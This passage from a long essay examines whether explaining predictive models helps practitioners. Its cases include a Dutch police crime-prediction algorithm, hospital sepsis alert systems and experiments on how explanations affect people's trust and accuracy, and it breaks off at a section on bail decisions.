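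In February 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that the police had quietly dropped CAS. In *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, the member of parliament El Abassi (2026) asked the justice minister whether it was true that CAS had never had clear goals or measurable criteria for success. The minister, Van Weel (2026), replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that the results of prevention are hard to measure and that CAS had helped several teams, but that its exact operational value was unclear. It no longer met current standards, and the police had decided that repairing it was not worth the effort. In August, Debrauwer and Davidson (2026) reported in *Politie-algoritme ‘voorspelde’ jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* that the police had used the algorithm for years without proof that it worked. At a station like the one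 Waardenburg studied, crime figures alone could hardly have provided that proof, because they would have reflected the intelligence officers' choices as much as the model's predictions.

Van Weel also assured parliament that CAS gave probabilities for areas, never for people, and that police action always required additional information and human judgement. That describes the model fairly, but in June 2018 human judgement put a man's name beside a prediction about nuisance. A Dutch law enforcement official quoted in the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas Netherlands* said in March 2026 that the police must understand their systems and be able to explain them in court. To explain that slide, they would have to account for Louisa's database search as well as the weights in CAS.

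## Hospital sepsis alerts: trust without an explained model

Nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina took on a job much like that of the Dutch intelligence officers. A model gave them predictions without reasons, and they had to persuade more senior colleagues to act. At Duke, the team that built the model chose not to explain individual predictions and tried to win trust by other means.

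The model looks for sepsis, a condition in which the body reacts to an infection with abnormal inflammation that can make organs fail. Sepsis kills more inpatients in American hospitals than anything else. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that sepsis causes 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the US, and associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and antibiotics, but they have no agreed standard for recognising it. Different definitions identify different patients, and experts who review the same cases often disagree about who had sepsis.

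### Sepsis Watch

Sendak, Futoma and colleagues describe Sepsis Watch, which they built and evaluated, in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019). An earlier alert at Duke had opened a pop-up more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. In 2016 a group of doctors proposed trying again, and their proposal became Sepsis Watch.

Its model has two parts. The first is a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a continuous curve from scattered points. It fills the gaps between hospital measurements, which arrive at irregular intervals, perhaps a pulse reading every few minutes and a blood test every few hours. The second is a recurrent neural network, which processes the patient's history in order, carrying information forward from each step to the next, and updates the patient's risk score every hour.

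A rapid response nurse checks the scores on an iPad. Patients who score above 60% appear in red, and patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black. The nurse calls the emergency doctor about each of them, and the doctor decides whether to treat. If the doctor agrees that the patient has sepsis, the nurse tracks the treatment in the app until it is complete. The clinicians had asked for this tracking because they thought most failures came from poor follow-up, not missed diagnoses.

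At the 60% threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20%, so one in five flagged patients turned out to have sepsis. That is too low for a doctor to treat a call about a red patient as a diagnosis, but it is quite good as a reason to go and see the patient.

Sendak and colleagues give several reasons for leaving the scores unexplained. Regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause. Experts disagree about what sepsis is, so it is unclear what a correct explanation would contain. No user could understand the whole network. The first reason seems the strongest. The Dutch intelligence officers needed the reason for a prediction to choose a response, whereas a doctor who has confirmed sepsis can start treatment without knowing why the score was high. The doctor might still want the reason when deciding whether to believe the alert.

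### Winning trust without explanations

Sendak and colleagues argue that trust in a technology comes from relationships. They recommend defining the problem with the people who have it, building relationships with them, respecting their professional discretion, and maintaining two-way feedback.

The team started in the emergency department because local records showed that over 40% of sepsis cases arose there. Clinicians specified the data the model would use and reviewed patients' charts to set the threshold. Before the launch, the system ran silently for three months, with four clinicians who had helped design it as its first users. Team members then spent two weeks training nurses one to one during their shifts. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers met every month to hear complaints, and the team replaced the user interface after two months in response to users' feedback.

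The team also showed clinicians individual patient cases at faculty meetings, including some the model had got wrong, and wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet in the style of a drug label. The sheet gives the model's accuracy, warns against using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and states that the model offers no rationale for high scores. It also says hospitals should stop using the model if staff raise concerns or its performance gets worse. The team registered a clinical trial in advance and discussed switching the system off if care did not improve.

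Duke therefore withheld reasons for single predictions but was open about almost everything else. Its experience shows that a hospital can bring an unexplained model into daily use, and *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint from the same group, reports that Sepsis Watch has run continuously since November 2018. The evidence that the four practices produced the trust is weaker. Sendak and colleagues did not compare the system with a version that gave reasons for its predictions, and they were describing their own project, though an independently funded anthropologist carried out 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. They also think staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later.

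It is also unclear how much patients benefited. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says compliance with the federal sepsis protocol, a set of steps that hospitals must report on, has doubled since the launch. But Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed 17 studies of that protocol, all observational, and found no moderate- or high-level evidence linking compliance to fewer deaths.

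### What the nurses added

The designers had planned for a nurse to phone the doctor and read out a risk category. Without being asked, nurses began opening the patient's full record before each call so they could answer the doctor's questions. Sendak and colleagues credit this habit with helping the system to work.

Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, found that doctors could be indifferent to the warnings or suspicious of them. When they asked why the model had picked out a patient, she says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call what the nurses did "repair work". A nurse had to phone a doctor who outranked her about the doctor's own patient, whom she had often not seen, and choose her words so that the doctor would listen without taking offence.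 Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that nurses drew on what they knew of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue this work, and that Sepsis Watch would not have functioned without it.

So the doctors at Duke did get explanations, but from nurses, who based them on the patient's record and not on the model. The Dutch intelligence officers also supplied their own reasons, but the nurses had less opportunity to mislead anyone, because the rules required a call about every flagged patient and the doctor could examine the patient within minutes. A nurse could still be wrong about why the model flagged a patient. If she mentions a fever but the score rose because of a blood test, the doctor may dismiss the alert after finding a harmless cause for the fever.

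Sendak and colleagues concede much of this. They conclude that model outputs need no explanation but clinical decisions do, and that turning outputs into decisions takes a lot of labour. A hospital that copies the software without paying for the nurses would be using an arrangement that Duke never tested.

### TREWS: an explanation few people had time to read

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, sends its alerts directly to doctors and nurses through the electronic patient record. The doctor confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it. TREWS also provides a simple feature attribution. For each measurement, it replaces the patient's value with the population average and calculates how much the predicted risk changes. Stars on the screen mark the measurements that change the risk most.

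Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed hospital. All preferred it to the previous rule-based alert, which one doctor called "irritating". Their comprehension of TREWS was poor by the definition used here. Most could not say how it differed from the old alert except that it used more measurements, and some believed that, like the old alert, it checked whether values had crossed set thresholds.

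This did not seem to bother them. They did not expect knowing the logic behind a particular alert to change their decisions, and they saw little value in the stars. They trusted TREWS because they had seen it used with different kinds of patients, because a colleague or head of department had recommended it, or because they had read how the developers validated it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the doctor's own.

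It probably helped that the developers decided early on, at the clinicians' request, to have TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. This gave doctors something to verify, but it lost some warning time. When interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before any symptoms appeared, the clinicians mentioned clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis, but none is reported to have asked for a better explanation.

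These were 20 continuing users at one hospital, and two of the researchers, Henry and Saria, had developed an earlier version of the score. What people say about explanations can also differ from what they do, as the nurse-scheduling study found. But figures from five hospitals suggest that clinicians did use TREWS in practice. They entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

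Adams and colleagues (2022) followed patients at the five hospitals over two years to see whether they did better, as described in Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022). *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that, among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a mortality rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for factors such as severity. It gives the relative reduction as 18.7%. Together, the absolute and relative reductions imply that about 14 in 100 patients died after a prompt confirmation and between 17 and 18 in 100 otherwise.

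That would be a large benefit if prompt confirmation caused it, but nobody randomly assigned patients to prompt or slow responses. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a slow response may indicate a small or overwhelmed team, whose patients would fare worse with or without an alert. If doctors respond fastest to patients who are obviously dying, the comparison could instead understate the benefit. The researchers adjusted for what they could measure, but their data may not have included a ward's workload on a particular night. TREWS was also switched on for everyone in the comparison, so the result concerns the speed of the response and cannot show how many patients would have died without TREWS.

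*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts and found only three that measured their effects in real care. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% with standard care. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced a different alert, and found that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points, though other changes in care over the same period could account for some of the fall. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses reported having told a doctor of the concern, which happened in about 55% of cases. This fits with what Elish and Watkins say about the importance of nurses.

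### The Epic model and the need for local checks

Validation can replace explanation only if someone carries it out. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals installed. University of Michigan researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at their own institution. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

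The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, although it sent alerts for 18% of all stays, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. So 843 of roughly 6,900 alerts were correct, or about one in eight. Epic had reported much better performance. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which the researchers considered clinically unhelpful. A hospital that read only the headline accuracy would not have known how much the definition mattered.

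The model also seems to have relied on doctors' suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a reported score of 87% for identifying high-risk patients fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. An alert is of little use to a doctor who already suspects sepsis. Managers at one large health system trusted the model enough to install it, but staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023.

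This case partly supports and partly weakens the argument that validation can replace explanation. Epic's first model was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the one in the Dutch CAS and far easier to explain than Duke's neural network, but its simplicity did not make it accurate. However, a plain list of its inputs, which included antibiotics, might have led a doctor to guess the problem years before the Michigan study. Such a list would explain the whole model rather than each alert, and presenting it would take a few minutes at a staff meeting.

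Epic released a second version in 2022, built from many small decision trees, which each hospital system can tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same visits. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, however, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

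Sepsis Watch has performed better at other hospitals, at least on past records. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on records from four emergency departments in Ohio and found areas under the curve of 0.906 to 0.960. The researchers came from Duke, the Ohio hospitals and the company that had licensed the model. Their definition of sepsis required a blood culture order, so the test counted only cases that a doctor had at some point suspected. The number of alerts still depended heavily on the threshold. In the preprint, a threshold of 0.1 at the busiest department would have produced 147 alerts a day, about 47 for each true case. A threshold of 0.6 would have produced 29 a day, one in five of them correct, and still caught 84% of cases. Valan and colleagues advise hospitals to run the model silently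 before choosing a threshold.

### Would staff notice if the model got worse?

A model that passes its tests can perform worse later, when patients, treatments or record-keeping change, which analysts call drift. Mayo Clinic Platform describes how changes in the patient population during the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted one sepsis algorithm. The objection to Duke's approach is that staff who trust a model without understanding it cannot tell when it has drifted.

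The objection looks serious given the figures. Suppose the share of correct calls at Duke fell from 20% to 15%. In 20 calls, a nurse would see, on average, three true cases instead of four. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take a few hundred carefully recorded calls, and patients the model missed would not generate any calls. Under the Model Facts sheet, hospitals should stop using the model if its performance deteriorates, but the people making and taking the calls are badly placed to notice.

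Explaining each score probably would not help them much, though. An odd explanation might expose a gross fault, such as a laboratory that has started to report results in different units. But if the model lost accuracy gradually, every explanation could look as sensible as before, and somebody would still have to count the errors. Duke's developers kept responsibility for this and put a 55-inch monitor in their office to display the model's scores. Errors are hard to count because alerts change what doctors do. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders can make the patient count as a sepsis case in the records and the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues say that this problem has no standard solution.

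Sendak and colleagues reply that medicine already depends on things doctors cannot explain. A doctor who orders a blood test knows how often it gives false positives and false negatives, but may know little about how the laboratory produces the result. The causes of many illnesses are also obscure, which is why a member of the team called the human body a black box. Doctors can still use the test because they know how reliable it is and someone else keeps it reliable.

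The comparison weakens at that last condition. Regulators oversee laboratory tests, but Sendak and colleagues describe the rules for machine learning as nascent, so hospitals must do much of the oversight themselves. A laboratory test for a chemical also measures much the same thing everywhere, whereas a sepsis score does not, as the thresholds of 14 and 37 show. The argument is sound for a hospital with engineers, a committee and a monitor like Duke's, but the comparison with a blood test is misleading for a small hospital that buys a model and switches it on.

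*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) cites interviews by Hassan and colleagues in which clinicians regarded explanations as essential, particularly when they disagreed with the AI. The TREWS users, however, said that in such cases they simply followed their own judgement. The difference may depend on what else the clinician can check. A doctor can examine a patient with suspected sepsis, order a blood test and look again in an hour. If a model predicts something with no visible sign yet, the clinician may have only the model's reasons to assess.

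Sendak and colleagues say that Duke used monthly reviews of individual cases to improve human understanding of sepsis, and that the model was not designed for that. The nurses became skilled at assessing patients from their records alone, apparently by preparing for the telephone calls. Some TREWS users worried about losing skills, and one had seen colleagues stop assessing patients and simply follow a tool. Doctors triaging chest pain once learned from a formula they did not use, but neither Duke nor Johns Hopkins reports switching off the alerts to test whether its staff had become better or worse at spotting sepsis themselves.

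## Experiments on explanations: more trust or more understanding

To find out what an explanation does, researchers need to show two groups of people the same cases and predictions, but give only one group the explanation. Neither the Dutch police nor the hospitals with sepsis alerts ran such a comparison. Many researchers have, mostly with lay people recruited online.

### A display that made a bad model look good

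A recent and worrying example is the bar exam experiment by Correll and colleagues, whose model failed every Black man and passed everyone else. The data covered about 20,000 candidates who sat the exam between 1991 and 1997. Since most of them passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time. A model that passed everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the discrimination made the model less accurate.

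Each participant saw one of three screens. In the Baseline condition, 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. In the Model condition, 27 people also saw statistics on its accuracy. In the Everything condition, 28 people saw all of this, plus charts of where the candidate stood on each feature and short profiles of similar past candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. Correll and colleagues call such material "trust junk", a term from earlier work by Wall and colleagues.

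Average trust scores were 16.8 in Baseline, 20.1 in Model and 25.3 in Everything, though only the difference between Baseline and Everything was statistically significant. People in Everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two conditions. They also followed 89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3%. They were more satisfied with the explanation and rated the model's fairness across race at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 in Baseline.

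Their understanding did not grow with their trust. Only three of the 83 participants, one in each condition, gave even a partly correct account of what determined the model's predictions, for instance by naming both race and family income. In Baseline, 12 of the 28 participants noticed some problem with race or gender, and the proportion was lower in the two conditions with more information. One participant praised the model for having no racial or gender bias.

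Correll and colleagues chose material they expected to mislead, so their result is a warning about what an explanation can do, not an estimate of what a typical one does. They had no condition with an honest and useful explanation. A chart of feature importance would have had two bars, race and gender, and would probably have revealed the problem. Each person also judged only eight candidates, so the error figure rests on few judgements per person. And people in the Baseline condition already followed three-quarters of the errors with hardly any explanation. Still, model dashboards ordinarily include accuracy figures, histograms and examples of similar cases, and an analyst could put them there in good faith.

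### A transparent model whose errors people missed

An obvious remedy is to show people exactly how the model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had already tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018).

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of features. The model used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, for some participants and eight for others. Some saw the weights ($1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom in the two-feature model), while others saw only the resulting price. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so these groups differed only in how much of the model they saw. Another group estimated prices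 without a model.

After ten practice apartments, for which they learned the true prices, participants went through twelve new ones. For each they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then estimated the price themselves. If *m* is the model's price, *g* the guess at it and *u* the participant's own estimate, the two main measures are:

simulation error = |*m* − *g*|

deviation = |*m* − *u*|

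A low simulation error indicates comprehension, and a low deviation indicates that the person stayed close to the model.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people using it, so everyone would have done better by copying it. In the first experiment, those who saw the two weights rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this made no difference to their estimates.

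At the end, the researchers tested whether people would catch a mistake by the model. They showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the model's weights, including $350,000 per bathroom, had the information they needed to spot the fault, yet they corrected the price less than people who could not see the weights. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the researchers divided all prices by ten to rule out confusion about New York's housing market.

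Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and that having just worked out the model's price may have pulled their own estimates towards it. Two further experiments support this. Seeing the weights no longer did harm when people estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model, or when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A professional appraiser might not need the message, but a doctor looking at a list of 40 weighted factors could similarly overlook something strange about the patient.

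In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's estimate. Those who had seen the model's two weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's, apparently because they had learned the rule and begun to use it themselves. This spoiled the measurement, so the researchers changed the design. For an analyst who hopes that practitioners will learn from a model, the pilot result is one of the more encouraging findings in this literature. But anyone who has learned to add $350,000 per bathroom has also learned the model's mistake, and misleading rules for bail decisions raise the same problem on a larger scale.

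### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Synergy, meaning that the combination does better than either people or the AI alone, is the test that matters to a hospital that could simply follow the model.

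The experiments scored people in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (mean score of the combination − mean score of the comparison) ÷ *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores, and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. Synergy compares the combination with the better of the person and the AI. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scored about 2.3 points below the better of the two.

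Across the 370 effect sizes, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), so the AI usually helped people.

The average combines very different results from tasks where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and tasks where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. The researchers guess that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to ignore the AI. This is discouraging for explaining models to practitioners, since analysts mostly build these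 models because they predict better than practitioners do.

Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into studying explanations. That goes a little far, because if some explanations help and others harm, the average effect may be near zero even though the choice between them matters a good deal.

The newest figures are slightly more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the results, yielding 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Synergy was again negative (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes included the AI's performance alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory, since experiments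 with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Explanations could also produce such a gain just by making people copy a better AI more often. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, and explanations written by language models raise separate questions.

### Outcome feedback

A practitioner who never learns how cases turned out cannot learn when to trust the model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that few had given people a chance to learn. The typical study consisted of one session with about 30 cases, no practice, and no outcome feedback, meaning that nobody told participants the right answer after each case. Only 10 studies had conditions with feedback.

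| | Synergy (Hedges' *g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The second interval includes zero, so explanations with feedback could have produced no synergy. The evidence for a difference between the two rows is stronger, with a 97% probability that synergy is higher with feedback. In experiments without explanations, feedback seemed to make little difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations may help mainly when people can check them against results. A doctor who sees a patient's age given as a reason for a prediction, and then finds out that such predictions are often wrong, can learn to discount them.

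This evidence is correlational, because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The comparison is between experiments with different tasks, models and people. If researchers happened to give feedback in tasks where people were about as good as the AI, feedback would look useful even if it did nothing. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. This is reassuring, but they could not adjust for characteristics that nobody had recorded. According to their list of the ten studies, only four combined feedback with explanations, and those four supply 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback.

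Experience without feedback does not seem to be enough to bring people's trust in line with an AI's performance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with an AI's score for how likely the lesion was to be cancer, a score for how reliable this prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The participants never learned which lesions were cancerous, and over the 15 cases their trust came no closer to the AI's real performance. Showing them good or bad examples beforehand had almost no effect. Telling them that blurring or rotating a picture could change the result had some effect on their ratings of single cases. Which cases people happened to see mattered more than anything the researchers told them in advance.

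Feedback also has to cover unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the true price after each of ten practice apartments, but all ten were ordinary, so participants could not learn how the model priced an apartment with unusually many bathrooms. In real work, feedback may come late or not at all. A doctor who treats suspected sepsis usually learns more within days, but the Dutch patrol officer who found nobody at a predicted hotspot could not tell whether the prediction had been wrong.

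### How much an explanation could have helped

When an explanation fails to help people, they may have misused it, or it may have contained nothing useful to them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to distinguish these cases using decision theory.

Their argument begins with an ideal reasoner who has all the facts of a case and knows exactly how they relate to the outcome. A computer produces the usual kinds of explanation from those same facts and the model's prediction. Such explanations therefore contain no information about the outcome that the ideal reasoner lacks, and cannot improve the reasoner's decisions. They can help ordinary people only by getting them to use facts they would otherwise miss or misjudge.

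That allows the researchers to calculate in advance how much room there is for improvement. Let *R*(·) be the average score of the ideal reasoner when given only what stands in the brackets. Then

room for improvement = *R*(facts) − *R*(people's decisions)

contribution of the explanation = *R*(people's decisions and explanation) − *R*(people's decisions)

The first quantity measures how much useful information people have left unused, and the second measures how much of it the explanation supplies directly. An explanation may also help indirectly by drawing attention to the right facts. The researchers can compare both quantities with the actual effect, which is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it.

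Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In the first, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Their decisions captured only about a fifth of the useful information in the text, so explanations could add a lot. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Most people can do this without help. The explanations gave them almost no information they had missed, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

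In a third version of the hotel experiment, the computer highlighted words at random, and accuracy still rose by 7 points. Random highlighting cannot show people which words suggest a review is fake. Perhaps it made them read more carefully, or it looked like evidence and made them follow the model more, which would raise accuracy if the model was better than they were. At least part of the gain from real highlighting may have the same cause, so higher accuracy does not prove that people understood the explanation.

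The experiment on book and beer reviews comes from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, one of the four studies that combined explanations with feedback. Participants could check the AI against the right answers, but the explanations still added nothing. Feedback may be necessary for an explanation to help, but it does not seem to be sufficient.

### Giving a range instead of a single example

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, report a more favourable result for interval counterfactual explanations. An ordinary counterfactual gives a single value for a feature. For example, the model would price a house €50,000 lower if the living area were 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as a living area between 90 and 100 square metres, which gives a broader idea of how the model behaves.

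The researchers asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, and the others got SHAP scores, single counterfactuals or intervals. In the first 20 trials, everyone saw the AI's estimate and learned the true price after answering. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. In the last 30 trials, people chose whether to leave the estimate to the AI or make it themselves, and again only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often. This was mostly sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. The advantage disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

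Röber and colleagues call intervals superior to the other explanations, which is more than the data support. Intervals did better than no explanation, but the differences among the three kinds of explanation were not significant.

The middle 20 trials are the most interesting for anyone who wants practitioners to learn, because they come close to an unaided test. People saw only the facts about the house and estimated both its true price and the AI's price before seeing the AI's answer or any explanation. None of the groups did significantly better than the others on either estimate. The intervals had helped people use the AI's price while it was on the screen, but had not measurably taught them to value a house or predict the AI's price. Perhaps 20 houses were too few to show learning, but these trials still don't justify the claim that intervals improve understanding.

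### Factory workers and radiologists

Most of these participants were lay people with little stake in their tasks. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested people who inspect images as part of their job. At a Siemens factory, every available worker on one shift checked 200 pictures of electronic products, for 9,600 assessments in all. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also got a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the AI suspected a defect.

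Workers with only the score reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, and workers with the heatmap reached 96.3%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of defective products a worker rejects and the share of faultless products the worker approves, so workers can't score well by approving everything. The AI alone scored 95.6%, and nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps beat it. They took about five seconds per picture, no longer than workers with only the score.

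The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with a heatmap. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

Heatmaps improved the scores of both factory workers and radiologists, but the two groups responded differently to the AI's wrong predictions. With heatmaps, factory workers followed correct predictions more often (98.6% against 93.5%) and wrong ones less often. Radiologists followed both correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%) and wrong ones more often. The heatmaps seem to have made factory workers better judges of the AI and radiologists more inclined to agree with it. The radiologists' scores still rose because the AI was usually right.

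### What separates the explanations that helped

Over-reliance is a better guide here than overall accuracy.

| | Errors followed with less explanation | Errors followed with more explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, bar exam (Correll and colleagues) | 75.3% | 89.3% |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays (Senoner and colleagues) | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Factory workers, electronic products (Senoner and colleagues) | 13.6% | 3.1% |

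The factory workers could check the explanation. A heatmap marked one spot on a circuit board, and a worker could compare that spot with the faultless product to see whether a component was missing. A radiologist can also look at the area a heatmap marks, but must still judge whether the shadow there is a lesion, having just seen the AI's assessment. In the bar exam experiment, nothing on the screen could have revealed the model's mistakes.

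Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that, as a general rule, an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues disagree. They say an explanation can also help by pointing people to facts they had neglected, even if it doesn't settle whether the AI is right. Both could be correct about different goals. Noticing neglected facts can raise a person's average score, but to catch a particular error, a practitioner needs something in the case that contradicts the model. The apartment with three bathrooms had such a detail in plain view, and people used it once a red message prompted them to look.

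Letting people experiment with a model does not seem to be what makes explanations useful. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied models that first identify features with familiar names, such as scaly skin, and then base their answers on them. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology used such a model to diagnose images of skin disease, and 104 lay people played blackjack with a model's advice. All the clinicians and 52 of the lay people could change a feature and see how the answer changed, but only 7 of the clinicians and 23 of those lay people did so. Explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's without significantly improving accuracy, and some of the trust the explanations created was misplaced. With so few clinicians, though, the study could easily have missed a benefit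 to them.

Professional knowledge probably matters, but the evidence is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, but in the 2026 update crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did. The radiologists were experts, yet the heatmaps led them to accept more errors.

The results also depend heavily on what researchers count as help. When a model performs better than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more, even random highlighting, tends to raise their scores. To test whether an explanation does more than increase agreement, an analyst can give practitioners past cases that include some of the model's known mistakes, show the explanations to half the practitioners, and count how many mistakes each group accepts.

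## Bail decisions: turning a model into a short rule

Most of the explanations in these experiments covered a single case, so participants had to read a new one for every apartment or X-ray. An analyst can instead simplify the whole model once, into a rule that practitioners can memorise and apply without a computer. Several research groups have tried this with the bail decisions that American judges make soon after an arrest.

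The judge must decide whether to release a defendant until trial on a promise to return, known as release on recognizance, or to require bail money first. Many defendants cannot raise the money and wait in jail. The judge weighs that burden against the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and, in many places, the danger to the public. A model built from the records of earlier defendants can estimate how likely someone is to miss court if released, but that estimate does not determine how many missed hearings must be prevented to justify jailing one more person.

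### A rule based on two facts

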